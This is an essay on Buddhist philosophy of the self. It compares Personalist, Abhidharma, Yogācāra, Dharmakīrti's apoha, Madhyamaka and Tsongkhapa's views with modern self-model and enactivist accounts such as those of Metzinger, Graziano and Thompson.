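Some Buddhists thought that this account left out the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy* describes the Personalists (Pudgalavādins), a group of schools that believed persons are real. According to a seventh-century Chinese traveller's figures, about a quarter of India's Buddhist monks belonged to the largest of these schools. Almost all of the Personalists' writings are lost. The only two surviving texts that discuss the self are poor Chinese translations, and much of the other evidence comes from the schools' opponents.

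The Personalists said that a person is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. They compared this to a fire and its fuel. People describe a fire by its fuel, as a wood fire or a straw fire, and it cannot burn without fuel. But a fire is neither the logs nor an arrangement of them.

Vasubandhu asks the Personalists whether the person is real or only nominal. If it is real, it must have a nature of its own, distinct from the aggregates. It must also have a cause, because otherwise it would be the eternal soul that all Buddhists reject. If it is nominal, he agrees with them. The Personalists accept neither description and say they speak of a person in dependence on the aggregates. Vasubandhu replies that if people use the word "person" because they perceive the aggregates, then the word names the aggregates, as with "milk".

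He then rejects the comparison with fire, arguing that fire and fuel are not an example of two things that are neither the same nor different. If the fuel is the wood and the fire is the flames, they are different because the wood comes first and the flames come from it, as curds come from milk. If the fire is only the heat in the burning wood and the fuel is its other elements, they are also different.

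The argument from "milk" still allows "person" to refer to something that depends on the aggregates, even if only the aggregates lead people to use the word. Similarly, people say that a friend is in pain when they see him wince, but "pain" does not name the wince. To rule out such a referent, Vasubandhu has to show that the aggregates alone can explain everything about persons.

The Personalists rejected the view that persons are only concepts applied to real parts, and their most interesting example is an ox. Destroying a living ox counts as killing, unlike smashing a clay one. But on their opponents' view, the elements of a living ox last only a moment anyway, so anyone can destroy only their arrangement, which is not ultimately real. The Personalists asked why killing the ox would then be worse than breaking the clay. Vasubandhu could answer that the living ox feels pain and would have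 had later pleasures. This explains much of the difference, but it describes the harm only as a change in which feelings occur, and the Personalists wanted to say that someone had suffered the harm.

The Personalists made a similar point about the Buddha's instruction to wish that all beings be happy. They doubted that anyone could feel such kindness towards a series of changing elements. They also cited a discourse in which the Buddha calls the aggregates a burden and the person its bearer. Their opponents could say that he was speaking conventionally, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opponents' explanations of the burden as strained.

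Das says that the Personalists seem to have held an emergentist theory. On this reading, a person arises when aggregates stand in certain relations, and has powers that the aggregates' own powers cannot fully explain. This makes sense of the claim that a person is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. A flame, for example, depends on its fuel at every moment but can spread to a curtain, which an unlit log cannot do. Vasubandhu's choice between a separate reality and a mere name omits things that depend on their parts but also have powers of their own. He would presumably reply that each moment of heat causes the next, first in the log and then in the curtain, and that nothing beyond these moments has spread.

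This is the Buddhist position closest to the idea of a constructed but real self. It only partly resembles modern theories of emergence, because the Personalists held that when a buddha dies and no aggregates remain, the person is not simply non-existent. An emergent person should disappear along with the aggregates, as a whirlpool does when the water becomes still.

### The afflicted mind

Nearly everyone feels like the owner of the stream, even if there is only a stream. The Yogācāra school proposed that a particular mental process causes this feeling. Its main texts include works under Vasubandhu's name, though scholars disagree about whether he is the same Vasubandhu. They describe an underlying "store consciousness", which carries the imprints of past deeds and experiences. The *Thirty Verses* compares it to a rushing river. Another process, the "afflicted mind", takes this stream as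 its object and mistakes it for a self. Four afflictions always accompany it: the view that there is a self, delusion about it, pride in it and love for it. The afflicted mind operates beneath ordinary thought, so a woman can give to a beggar out of real generosity and still have a sense that "I" am giving.

This is much like a self-model that misdescribes its target. The stream exists, at least at this level of analysis, but people mistake it for a lasting owner. The mistake comes before any considered belief, so a monk who accepts the doctrine of no-self can still feel like a self, just as an amputee who knows her hand is gone can still feel it.

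But Graziano thinks that the brain models its attention because the model helps to control it, whereas the Yogācāra texts describe no useful function for the afflicted mind, which produces attachment and stops permanently when a person becomes fully liberated. Graziano's model is also about a process in a living brain, while the afflicted mind is directed at a stream that has carried imprints through earlier lives. Prueitt (2016) explains in *Carving out Conventional Worlds* that Vasubandhu and Dharmakīrti ultimately regarded even the division between subject and object as an error caused by such imprints. On that view, correcting the mistake about the owner would not make the rest of experience accurate.

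Yogācāra philosophers inferred that there is an afflicted mind partly because attachment to self persists when a person is not thinking about herself, or is not consciously thinking at all. This is weak evidence for a continuous process, because a dormant disposition that later became active again would have the same effect.

### One word for many different things

Vasubandhu says that useful concepts track the elements, but this does not explain how one concept can apply to many different elements. Dharmakīrti gave the most influential Buddhist answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011), he counts something as real only if it has causal powers. Only particulars, such as this blue at this place and moment, have such powers. Blueness in general would have to be in many places at once and would have no effects of its own.

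He also argues that every real thing is momentary, because real things are always causing something and nothing can produce a new effect while staying exactly the same. If an unchanged thing seems to produce something new when circumstances change, the real cause is the new circumstances. An epidemiologist reasons like this when she discounts a factor that was present long before an outbreak. The argument is not conclusive, since one could say that a spark and unchanged gunpowder cause an explosion together.

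If all particulars are different and momentary, every general concept ignores differences. Dharmakīrti explains this with the theory of apoha, or "exclusion", which he took over from the philosopher Dignāga. Prueitt (2023), in *Apoha*, uses the example of a person who looks at a field of animals and wants milk. If she treated each animal at each moment as unique, her past experience would not help her. But animals somewhat like these have given milk before, so she rules out whatever would not serve her purpose, such as a bull or a fence post. The remaining animals differ in colour, size and temper, but she ignores these differences because they do not matter for getting milk, and judges that the animals are all cows.

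Dharmakīrti considers this judgement mistaken, because it treats different animals as the same when they share no "cowness". But it is reliable, because the animals have the power to give milk. Her goal also affects which animals she groups together. If any milk would do, she could have included the goats.

Different creatures can therefore apply different concepts to one thing and all be right. Dharmakīrti imagines a dead body in a cremation ground. An ascetic who has come to meditate on death sees a repulsive human corpse, and ignores how it differs from his own body so that he can think "I too will die". A dog sees food. It ignores how the body differs from the dead bird it ate yesterday, and takes no interest in the wood stacked for the funeral. Both judgements are correct, because the body can support the ascetic's meditation and also feed the dog. Dharmakīrti concludes that the concepts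 are not features of the body itself. But things still limit which judgements about them will work, since a dog that took the firewood for food would go hungry.

Habit influences concepts, as goals do. Dharmakīrti holds that past experience leaves imprints that make some ways of grouping things come more readily than others. For example, a boy whose father is also his teacher sees him coming and thinks "father" rather than "teacher", because that habit is stronger.

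Momentariness makes a judgement harder to check, because the particular thing the dog saw no longer exists by the time the dog eats. Dharmakīrti says that practical life depends on creatures making two further errors. They treat things in the world as real instances of their concepts, and they treat a thing and its later effects as one continuing thing. The dog eats a causal descendant of what it saw, which is close enough because the descendant can still nourish it.

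### Is exclusion circular?

Kumārila, a philosopher of the rival Mīmāṃsā school, objected that the theory is circular. If "cow" means "not a non-cow", one must already know what a cow is to know what to exclude. Dharmakīrti replied that his opponents face the same difficulty, since nobody understands "cow" without also understanding what the word rules out. His reply shows at most that people learn the two together, and it does not explain why exclusion should come first.

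His causal account is a better reply. Someone points to a blue thing and tells a listener "this is blue". Later, other blue things cause perceptions that lead the listener to make the same judgement without having to define "non-blue". Exclusion then explains what the blue things have in common. Each differs from everything that does not have this effect, but they share no real property.

A defender of universals will say that the blue things do have something in common, the power to cause that judgement. Dharmakīrti answers with the example of several plants that all relieve fever, each in its own way, with no common feature that explains why. He thinks the same is true of blue things. But two cases of relief, or two judgements that something is blue, are also different particulars, so calling them the same effect already groups them. Dharmakīrti can trace this grouping to habit, and Prueitt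 argues that modern critics give too little attention to Dharmakīrti's Yogācāra account of imprints. This will not satisfy a realist, because imprints explain why creatures treat things as the same without showing that anything is the same.

### Was Dharmakīrti a pragmatist?

Dharmakīrti tests a judgement by whether it helps someone reach a goal, so some scholars read him as a pragmatist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this reading confuses what makes a judgement true with what justifies accepting it. If a vase holds water, its owner has good reason to think that she saw a vase rather than an illusion, but "true" does not simply mean "useful". Success is not enough for knowledge either, because a lucky guess can succeed and knowledge has to come about in a reliable way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti* adds that his idea of causal power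 includes a seed's power to produce a sprout, whether or not anybody wants it to.

Prueitt emphasizes goals more and describes the use of language as "purely pragmatic". The two readings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish powers from concepts. A cow has the power to give milk whether or not anyone wants it, but the decision to group animals by that power depends on someone wanting milk. The concept "cow" is therefore not arbitrary for someone who wants milk, though a creature with other goals could do without it.

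### Is "I" a useful error?

"I" seems to work in much the same way as "cow". Suppose a man packs an umbrella in the morning because he thinks "I would get wet this evening without it". On Dharmakīrti's account, none of this morning's bodily and mental events will still exist in the evening. The man ignores the differences between the morning's events and the evening's because the first will cause the second, and because packing the umbrella now will affect what happens then. He doesn't apply "I" to his neighbour's evening, since the umbrella will do nothing for her. He is wrong to think that he will be the same thing in the evening, but the judgement tracks real causal connections and keeps him dry.

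Yet *Self, No-Self, and Salvation* (Eltschinger and Ratié 2013) shows that Dharmakīrti equated the false view of a self with ignorance, the root of rebirth and suffering. He judged this view much more harshly than the concept "cow".

The two verdicts are compatible if one concerns "I" as a label for the events in one stream, and the other concerns the false view that the stream also contains something that stays the same, owns the other events and controls them. Vasubandhu similarly says that people mistake the aggregates for an agent, a subject and something under their control. Since no particular has the powers of such an owner, expectations based on the false view will sometimes fail. A man who expects his body to remain as he wants it will be disappointed, as the Buddha told the five monks. The label passes Dharmakīrti's own practical test, which the false view fails in this respect.

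A milkmaid can believe that all her cows share a real cowness and still get milk. A false belief in a self that owns the parts could be equally harmless. To show that it is harmful, Dharmakīrti needs the psychological claim that the belief causes attachment, which causes suffering, and his theory of concepts does not establish that claim. Whether the belief is useful also depends on the goal, since it might help someone plan for the evening and still make them unhappy.

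Vasubandhu accepts that believing in a lasting self has practical benefits. In Das's account, he thinks that self-love, which rests on this mistaken belief, leads people to make sacrifices for their own future, such as saving money. But he also describes bodhisattvas, who postpone their own liberation to help others. They care about other people's future suffering without believing that those people are themselves. If this is possible, people could also save for their old age without believing in a lasting self, much as they save for a child. The label "I" would then be a useful error, like "cow", and the belief in an owner would be a harmful addition that people could do without.

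The philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, however, argues that Buddhists find the same problem in all conventional things, including cows, and that the self is only the most obvious case. People become attached to whatever they take to be ultimately real, and a farmer can be attached to his cows.

### How far the comparison with compression goes

Dharmakīrti's concepts resemble the London Underground map. The milkmaid ignores the cows' colours because they do not matter for her purpose, just as Beck ignored the streets. The ascetic and the dog use different concepts because they have different purposes, and both can rely on their concepts despite the errors in them, as passengers rely on the map. The world still limits which concepts and maps will work.

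Compression, though, starts from a longer description, and Dharmakīrti's particulars are not descriptions. He thinks words cannot capture them as they are. A concept also adds something, because it makes different things appear to share a nature. The map adds something too when it draws curved tracks as straight lines, but a method that only removed detail would not.

Momentariness, the view that things exist only for a moment, is a larger difference. An engineer who compresses a photograph can keep the original and measure how much detail was lost. For Dharmakīrti, the original is gone by the time anyone checks, and only its causal descendants remain. Metzinger and Graziano assume that an organism lasts while its brain revises a model of it. Dharmakīrti would say that the lasting organism is a product of ignoring differences, so what the brain models is already partly conceptual.

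The two accounts also differ on why creatures ignore some details and not others. In the predictive account, what a brain ignores depends on evolution and learning. Dharmakīrti appeals to imprints from a series of lives with no beginning. Someone who doubts rebirth could replace these imprints with evolution and upbringing and keep most of his theory of concepts, but his theory of liberation would change more, because it concerns how to end the series of lives. Prueitt describes two Hindu philosophers of the tenth and eleventh centuries, Utpaladeva and Abhinavagupta, who accepted rebirth and adopted much of the theory of exclusion. They denied, however, that beginningless imprints could explain how an undivided consciousness comes to experience a world of separate subjects and objects.

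Finally, an engineer designing a compressed model takes its purpose for granted and asks how much detail she can discard before the model stops being good enough for that purpose. Dharmakīrti also wants people to question the purpose, because he thinks many of their desires come from believing in a self. If he is right, the belief's usefulness in satisfying those desires is a weak reason to keep it. Someone without the belief would still need food and shelter, and could still use the word "I" to ask for them.

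## The Madhyamaka view that nothing exists by its own nature

Vasubandhu and Dharmakīrti both thought that analysing a person eventually ends at momentary elements or particulars, whose nature doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Nāgārjuna, who lived before both of them, had already argued against earlier Abhidharma thinkers that analysis has no such endpoint. In his view, the pains, colours and moments of consciousness in a stream have no more intrinsic nature than the person does.

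According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nāgārjuna*, Nāgārjuna accepts intrinsic nature in the sense that fire is hot and whatever stops being hot is no longer fire. He rejects the kind that would let fire, heat or anything else exist independently of everything else and so serve as a foundation for the rest of the world. Since ancient times, critics have replied that then nothing could exist at all, because a person who depends on elements cannot exist if there are no elements. Nāgārjuna's followers, the Mādhyamikas, answer that they reject only independent existence.

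### From "caused" to "empty"

Abhidharma philosophers agreed that every element in the stream has causes, but they thought it could still have an intrinsic nature. A moment of pain, for example, can have a cause and still be pain, however people classify it. Nāgārjuna therefore can't refute intrinsic nature just by pointing out that things have causes.

Nāgārjuna asks how a cause and its effect could be related if each existed independently. An effect might come from itself, from something else, from both or from neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an explosion.

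If the explosion came from itself, it would already be present among the petrol, the oxygen and the spark, but it isn't. If it came from something wholly independent of it, nothing would connect the two. Candrakīrti argues in *Entering the Middle Way* (translated 2020) that a rice seed would then be as foreign to a rice sprout as a barley seed is. The third option, that a thing comes from both itself and something else, is like a sculptor carving a statue that the marble already contained as a possibility. This description is reasonable, but the block, the sculptor and the statue have these roles only in relation to one another. If things came from neither, anything could come from anything, and Candrakīrti points out that nobody would bother to sow seed.

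Nāgārjuna does not deny that seeds produce sprouts, but he concludes that it is a mistake to assume causes and effects are independent. His argument shows only that they depend on one another. To show that they also depend on minds, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an explosion caused by petrol, oxygen and a spark. The petrol would exist without the explosion, but people group the three together as "the cause" only because they want to explain the explosion. The philosopher Mark Siderits adds the principle that whatever essentially involves something constructed is itself constructed. For example, a book about the longest game of chess essentially involves chess, which people made up. So if causation is constructed, and the elements are essentially causes and effects, the elements are constructed too.

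Scholars still dispute this inference. A realist can say that people choose which conditions to mention, but the petrol burns whatever they choose. Nāgārjuna argues case by case rather than giving a single argument that covers everything. He takes whatever an opponent regards as independent and tries to show that it depends on something, so his general conclusion is only as secure as these particular arguments.

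### Verse 24.18

The best-known statement of the view is verse 24.18 of Nāgārjuna's main work, the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā*. An opponent has just objected that if everything is empty, nothing arises or ceases, so suffering has no origin and cannot end, and Buddhist practice is pointless. Nāgārjuna replies that the opponent's own view has this problem, because if suffering were what it is independently of everything else, no cause could produce it and no practice could end it.

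*The Three Truths as Madhyamaka Exegesis* (Macor, 2024) translates the verse that follows. The verse identifies dependent origination with emptiness, and emptiness with both "dependent designation" and the middle way.

Candrakīrti explains the first identification with a sprout. The sprout depends on causes and conditions to appear, so it does not arise with an intrinsic nature, which is what "empty" means. He explains the second with a chariot, which people call a chariot on the basis of its wheels and other parts. The middle way avoids both the view that the chariot exists by itself and the view that it does not exist at all. The general conclusion, in the next verse, is that nothing arises independently, so everything is empty.

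Many modern readers think the verse declares the two truths identical, because they take dependent origination to be the conventional truth and emptiness to be the ultimate truth. Macor finds little support for this in the Indian commentaries. He prefers a reading on which whatever arises dependently does not really arise at all. On this reading, Nāgārjuna is not explaining how ordinary things come about.

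Candrakīrti is less severe in *Entering the Middle Way*, where he compares a vase with the son of a barren woman. Neither exists ultimately, but people encounter vases in everyday life and never encounter such a son.

### Why emptiness is also empty

Qingmu, an early commentator whose work survives in Chinese, writes that emptiness is itself empty, and that Buddhists speak of it only to guide people. On his account, emptiness is not what really exists behind the chariots and persons.

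This follows from the verse, because if emptiness is a matter of dependent designation, people can speak of it only in dependence on something that is empty. A chariot's emptiness is a fact about the chariot and would not remain without it. Nāgārjuna argues elsewhere that "empty" has meaning only in contrast to "not empty", and that there is nothing non-empty to provide the contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emptiness as a corrective to a mistake. If a man thinks there is a burglar in his kitchen, he needs to learn that there isn't one, but the burglar's absence is not another thing in the kitchen.

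McGuire (2015), in *The Madhyamaka Speaks to the West*, accordingly treats Madhyamaka as an attitude towards worldviews, not another worldview. Candrakīrti similarly says that he has no thesis. After he argues that a cause cannot produce its effect either by touching it or without touching it, an opponent asks whether his refutation touches what it refutes. Candrakīrti replies that this dilemma is a problem only for someone with a thesis, who takes the proof and its conclusion to be real. An unreal argument can still be useful, just as people use the unreal face in a mirror to put on make-up.

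### The chariot in seven ways

Candrakīrti thinks that refuting the permanent soul some Indian philosophers believed in is not enough to end our clinging to an "I". Animals have no notion of such a soul, yet they also cling to an "I". He says a Buddhist who expects to lose this clinging by refuting the soul is like a man who sees a snake in the wall of his house and comforts himself that there is no elephant there.

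He therefore looks for the ordinary self, and works through seven ways in which a chariot might be related to its parts.

1. *The chariot is different from its parts.* It could then turn up without any wheels or axle. Similarly, nobody has ever found a self apart from the aggregates.
2. *It is identical with its parts.* There are many parts, so there would be many chariots, and five aggregates would make at least five selves. The aggregates also pass away at every moment, so one self would act and another would experience the results.
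3. *It owns its parts.* Foundations of Buddhist Thought (2021) compares this to owning a bicycle, which a person can leave somewhere and walk away from. A self that owned its aggregates in this way could appear without them, like a farmer without his sheep.
4. *It is in its parts.* This makes sense only if chariot and parts are separate, as milk is separate from the jug that holds it. The same is true of a self in the aggregates.
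5. *Its parts are in it.* This also requires two separate things, and so does the idea that the aggregates are in the self.
6. *It is the collection of its parts.* A heap of unassembled parts would then be a chariot. For the same reason, the aggregates do not make a self merely by occurring together.
7. *It is their shape.* Each wheel has the same shape before and after assembly, so if there was no chariot in the wheels' shapes before, there is none in them afterwards. A self could not be a shape in any case, unless it were only a body, since thoughts and feelings have no shape.

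The argument about shape seems weak, because a chariot-maker changes how the parts are arranged even if no single part changes shape. Candrakīrti answers that his opponents do not count a collection as real, and that something unreal cannot have a real shape. This works against Vasubandhu, who agrees that wholes are not ultimately real, but a philosopher who thinks arrangements are real could reject the premise. Even then, the arrangement would depend on the parts, so the chariot would not exist by itself.

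Vasubandhu might also defend the second option by saying that the moments of a life belong to one stream, so later moments inherit the results of earlier ones. Candrakīrti replies that two men, Maitreya and Upagupta, do not form one stream because they are different, and that moments with separate intrinsic natures would be just as different from one another. The obvious answer is that the moments of one life are causally connected, unlike those of two different men. Candrakīrti thinks he has already ruled out this answer with his arguments about causation, so his reply depends largely on whether those arguments succeed.

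### What the analysis leaves

None of the seven options is a chariot, yet people can still ride in one. Candrakīrti says that people speak of a chariot in dependence on its parts, "without analysis and through everyday convention alone". In that sense, a chariot has parts and moves, just as a person has a body and mind and acts. Candrakīrti tells his readers not to undermine these conventions.

Each of the seven options is an account of what a chariot is apart from people's practice of calling things chariots. With dependent designation, Candrakīrti describes that practice instead, so it is not an eighth option that the analysis overlooked. The philosopher Jay Garfield marks the difference by saying that persons exist and selves do not.

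So far this resembles Vasubandhu's view that "person" is a useful name for a stream. But Vasubandhu treats the elements of the stream as real, while Candrakīrti says that the parts disappear with the whole, as they do when a chariot burns. He is right in one sense, since nothing can be a part without a whole, but if a chariot is only taken apart, its wheels are still wheels. Candrakīrti would then apply the seven options to a wheel and its spokes. They are harder to apply to a single moment of pain, which has no such parts, so there he has to rely mainly on the argument that causes and effects are not independent.

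### Which conventions are better?

Vasubandhu can say that a useful concept of a person tracks the elements, and Dharmakīrti can test a judgement by the causal powers of particulars. But a Mādhyamika has nothing outside convention to appeal to, so it is hard to see what makes one convention better than another.

Candrakīrti sometimes seems to let public opinion decide what exists. He cites a scripture, quoted in *Madhyamaka Buddhist Meta-ethics* (Finnigan, 2015), in which the Buddha says that he does not argue with the world and accepts whatever people generally agree exists. Tillemans (2011) warns in *How far can a Madhyamika Buddhist reform conventional truth?* that this can lead to "dismal relativism", in which truth is whatever ordinary people accept and nobody can show that they are all mistaken.

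A woman says "I am the one who promised yesterday" to a friend who remembers the promise, and a man born in 1980 says "I am Napoleon". Everyone accepts her statement and rejects his, so public opinion is right in both cases. But if the man persuaded his whole village, the relativist view would imply that he is Napoleon, at least in the village. It would also imply that the woman never made the promise if she and her friend both forgot it.

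Candrakīrti has a partial defence. He distinguishes healthy senses from impaired ones, such as diseased eyes that see hairs floating in the air. People themselves call such appearances false, so convention includes ways of correcting mistakes. He would presumably treat the man's belief in the same way. This defence works for one deluded man, but less well for a village where the people who should correct him share his belief.

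### Tsongkhapa's tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gelukpa* describes a Tibetan tradition that goes back to Tsongkhapa (1357–1419), who developed a nominalist version of Madhyamaka. His *Great Treatise on the Stages of the Path* gives three conditions for something to exist conventionally. Ordinary cognition must know it, no other reliable conventional knowledge may contradict it, and reasoning about whether things exist intrinsically must not refute it, as it would if someone claimed that the thing ultimately existed.

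The woman's statement passes the tests. She remembers promising, her friend heard her, and nothing else that people know contradicts this. An analysis of her aggregates will not find a person who stays the same from one day to the next, but she did not claim to be such a person. Tsongkhapa distinguishes failing to find something by such an analysis from refuting it. Her statement would have failed the third test if she had meant that an unchanging owner of her body and mind made the promise.

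The man's statement fails the second test, even in the village. Napoleon died in 1821, and parish registers and the man's own birth certificate show that he is someone else. The villagers could discover this by ordinary means, so their agreement does not make him right. The second test is therefore a better standard than public opinion.

But Tsongkhapa has to explain what makes conventional knowledge reliable. Saying that it is reliable because people accept it brings back the relativist problem, and saying that it is reliable because it matches how things are in themselves brings back intrinsic nature. He can say that people check one source of knowledge against others, such as a memory against a letter, and that no source is the final authority. People do check claims this way, but two bodies of knowledge could each be internally consistent and still disagree.

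Rebirth makes the second statement harder to judge. Tsongkhapa believed in rebirth, and the man might mean only that his stream of aggregates continues Napoleon's, which a birth certificate would not contradict. Finnigan reports that Tillemans raises a similar difficulty about karma. Its workings are supposed to be beyond ordinary cognition, so a philosopher who accepts only what ordinary people can know has trouble appealing to it.

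### Fictions and ultimate truth

Another reply is that conventional truths are true only within a useful fiction. Finnigan says that Tillemans considers a version of this for morality. J. L. Mackie held that moral judgements are false because there are no moral facts, and Richard Joyce suggests that people could keep using them as a fiction. A Mādhyamika could likewise say that statements about persons are literally false, because speakers assume that persons have intrinsic natures, but that "I am the one who promised yesterday" is true within the fiction, as "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in Conan Doyle's stories.

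"I am Napoleon" is false in the same story, in which Napoleon died on Saint Helena. But the man who says it has his own story, in which he is the emperor. A fictionalist can reply that the ordinary story is more useful, but then usefulness is what distinguishes the true claim from the false one, and calling it a story adds little. Fictionalism is also hard to reconcile with Candrakīrti's wish not to argue with the world, because people who make promises don't think they are telling a story.

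Siderits sums up Madhyamaka by saying that the ultimate truth is that there is no ultimate truth. He avoids the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two senses of "ultimate truth". The first is what a person must understand to become liberated, and the second is a statement that describes reality as it is independently of all concepts. Siderits means that to become liberated, a person must understand that no statement describes reality in this way.

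On this reading, neither the woman's statement nor the man's is ultimately true, because no statement can be. Conventional truth is therefore not a poor substitute for something better. But this doesn't explain why her statement is conventionally true and his isn't. To explain that, a Mādhyamika can borrow the standard that Siderits finds in Abhidharma, which is usefulness given people's interests and limited powers of thought. People who treat the woman as the one who promised can rely on her today, while villagers who treat the man as Napoleon and send for his army will not get one.

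The army's absence is also a conventional fact, but it still spoils the villagers' plan. Conventions can constrain one another, and some can serve our goals better than others, even though none has a foundation. In this sense, a person can be constructed without being arbitrary. A Mādhyamika would reject only the stronger claim that every adequate description of the world, for every possible creature, must include persons.

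The word "convention" can also make these practices sound more optional than they are. Westerhoff, in *Madhyamaka and modern Western philosophy*, points out that people cannot simply leave such conventions the way they can leave a game. Some of them may rest on assumptions that infants make before they learn to speak. He also asks why a crystal structure explains the hardness of ice better than invisible little men who hold the molecules together. He suggests that each context has its own stopping point for explanations, which people treat as basic there even though it isn't basic in every context. This accounts for how explanations can end, but not for why the little men are a worse explanation. A better reason to prefer the crystal structure is that it also helps people predict when the ice will melt.

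### Can convention justify morality?

Even if conventions settle who made the promise, they may not settle whether breaking it is wrong. Finnigan and the philosopher Koji Tanaka argued in 2011 that Madhyamaka cannot justify its basic moral judgements, such as that compassion is good. Tillemans answered that it can, because Candrakīrti's followers accept what the world accepts, including its basic moral intuitions.

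Finnigan replies that people agree about cows and tables far more than they agree about morals. A modern physicist and a cowherd of Candrakīrti's time would both see someone herding cows on a mountain. But people in the same community disagree about abortion, veganism and female circumcision. She considers the response that they share basic principles and disagree only about the facts or about who the principles apply to. This may be true in many cases, but showing that it is true in all of them would be a large undertaking.

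She then tries several ways to rescue Tillemans's answer. If "the world" means a particular group, a group that thinks compassion is bad will be equally justified. The same can happen if the majority decides, because majorities change. A Mādhyamika could appeal to the fact that all sentient beings avoid pain, but this alone does not show that pain is bad. He could also treat moral judgements as expressions of approval rather than statements of fact, but that is a philosopher's theory, and ordinary people do not think of their judgements this way.

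Finnigan argues strongly that convention can't prove a basic moral judgement to someone who rejects it. But few moral theories can do that, and she suggests that other Buddhists may be no better off. Tillemans's answer still works for much ordinary moral reasoning. A woman who already accepts that people should keep their promises can infer that she should keep hers, and emptiness gives her no reason to stop reasoning this way.

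### No exempt basis

Theories that explain the self as a model usually assume that whatever does the modelling is real. Metzinger accepts that the organism and its brain exist. Graziano calls awareness a caricature of attention but considers attention itself a real process in the brain. Others might start from the signals that reach the brain.

Westerhoff compares this kind of view to biscuit-making. Concepts are the cutters, and the world is the dough. Even if people make all the shapes, the dough was there before they cut it.

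Candrakīrti argued against a Buddhist version of this view. Some Yogācāra philosophers said that external objects are only appearances, but that the mind in which they appear exists intrinsically. He replied that mind and matter both exist in everyday life but that neither exists under analysis, so there is no reason to keep the mind as a basis for everything else.

A modern Mādhyamika would say the same about brains. A brain depends on its cells and blood supply, and on the concepts people use to distinguish it from the rest of the body. If those people are themselves constructed by their brains, the dependence is circular. Westerhoff argues that such circles need not be contradictory. He mentions a consistent form of set theory in which a set can contain itself, though this shows only that the structure is possible. He goes further and defends irrealism, the view that there is no mind-independent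 world behind our representations.

None of this gives a Mādhyamika a reason to reject neuroscience. She can accept Metzinger's account of why an amputee feels a phantom hand. She can also accept that the brain exists in a way that the phantom hand does not, since surgeons can find the brain but not the hand. But she would deny that the brain exists independently while the person is merely its construction. In her view, people designate the brain, the person and neural signals in dependence on other things.

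## The view that the self is constructed and real

The philosopher Evan Thompson (2016), in *Précis of Waking, Dreaming, Being*, compares a self to a dance. A dance exists only while somebody is dancing, and it is nothing apart from the dancing, but it is real. Thompson thinks a self is a continuing process, which he calls "I-making" after the Sanskrit term *ahaṃkāra*. He agrees with Metzinger that there is no unchanging inner owner, but he rejects the conclusion that the self is an illusion created by the brain, a view he calls "neuro-nihilism".

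On this account, the self changes over the course of a day. A woman putting up a shelf experiences herself as a body among tools. If her mind wanders to tomorrow's meeting, she identifies with the self she imagines there. As she falls asleep, the boundary between her and the world seems to dissolve. It returns in her dreams, where she identifies with one figure in a world her mind has produced. If she realises that she is dreaming, she thinks of herself as both the figure in the dream and the person dreaming it.

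### From no-self to self-making

Thompson's account grew out of *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which he wrote with the biologist Francisco Varela and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The book drew on the Buddhist denial of a self and proposed an "enactive" approach to the mind. In *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, Thompson (2025) explains that they took from Madhyamaka the idea that the objects people know depend on causes, on parts, and on how a perceiver or thinker puts them together. Colour was one of their main examples. Thompson thinks an animal's ways of perceiving and acting help make colours what they are, because different species see colours so differently. He and his co-authors held more generally that minds and worlds develop together through a history of action.

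Since 2007 Thompson has defended a more positive account of the self. In *Sellarsian Buddhism* he describes it as an emergent process that depends on a living body and a social setting. He argues that depending on other things does not make the self unreal.

### Cells and chariots

The enactive account of selfhood begins with organisms that have no thoughts about themselves. A bacterium uses nutrients to make, among other things, the molecules of its own membrane. The membrane holds the cell's chemicals together, which allows the reactions that make the membrane to continue. Enactivists call such a system autonomous because its own processes produce and maintain the boundary and parts they depend on. They call its identity precarious because the cell falls apart if those processes stop. The conference abstract *What is the Enactive Account of the Human Self?* adds that such a system engages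 with the world from the standpoint of its own survival. For example, a bacterium responds to sugar as food.

A wheelwright builds a chariot, and people decide which pieces belong to it and when to replace them. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson asks why anyone should take an artefact as the model for a person when an organism is available. Organisms make and maintain themselves as individuals while constantly replacing their material. Bacteria kept themselves distinct from the surrounding water long before there was anyone to name them, so an organism's unity does not depend on how people talk.

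In this fairly strong sense, a self can be constructed without being arbitrary. The designers of a transit map choose its purpose, whereas an organism's boundary serves the organism's own survival, and whether that boundary holds does not depend on an observer's interests.

Thompson, whom Garfield (2016) quotes in *Reflections on Reflectivity*, also requires that a system can attend to its changing experiences and think of itself as their subject. A bacterium cannot do this. Memory and anticipation make it possible over time. A man who remembers yesterday's quarrel and dreads tomorrow's apology thinks of both as his. Garfield has asked whether the bodily patterns that Thompson describes are what people grasp when they think of themselves as selves. Thompson answers that people first grasp their living body, and that empathy and upbringing add an autobiographical and social self.

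These additions need their own defence. Severe dementia can destroy much of a person's life story while the organism goes on repairing itself, so the organism's unity does not prove that the self of that story is equally real.

Enactivists disagree about whether the body or social relations matter more to the self. Miriam Kyselo holds that a human self is mainly a network of social relations that sustains itself through a living body. Michelle Maiese holds that it is a living body that society shapes. *What is the Enactive Account of the Human Self?* follows Varela in treating both as useful descriptions at different levels, because it interprets enactivism to mean that every account of the self is a model an observer builds for some purpose. This resolves the disagreement but weakens Thompson's contrast between organisms and chariots, because if an observer's purposes help determine which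 systems to pick out, an organism's unity is less independent of observers than his objection suggests.

### The reply that every composite is conventional

A Buddhist philosopher can point out that a cell has parts too. Vasubandhu would break it down into momentary elements, and Candrakīrti would not find it in its membrane, its other parts or anywhere else. Its self-repair would then be one more causal process among things that people group as "a cell".

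Thompson expects this reply and answers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that it makes the case against selves depend on a debatable metaphysical theory about all composite things, with no special connection to persons. His answer works well against the chariot comparison, which was supposed to make the claim about persons easier to accept. It does not refute the general theory, for which Nāgārjuna and Candrakīrti have separate arguments. But if that theory is right, a person is conventional in the way that a bacterium or a mountain is, and it would be odd to single out the self as an illusion.

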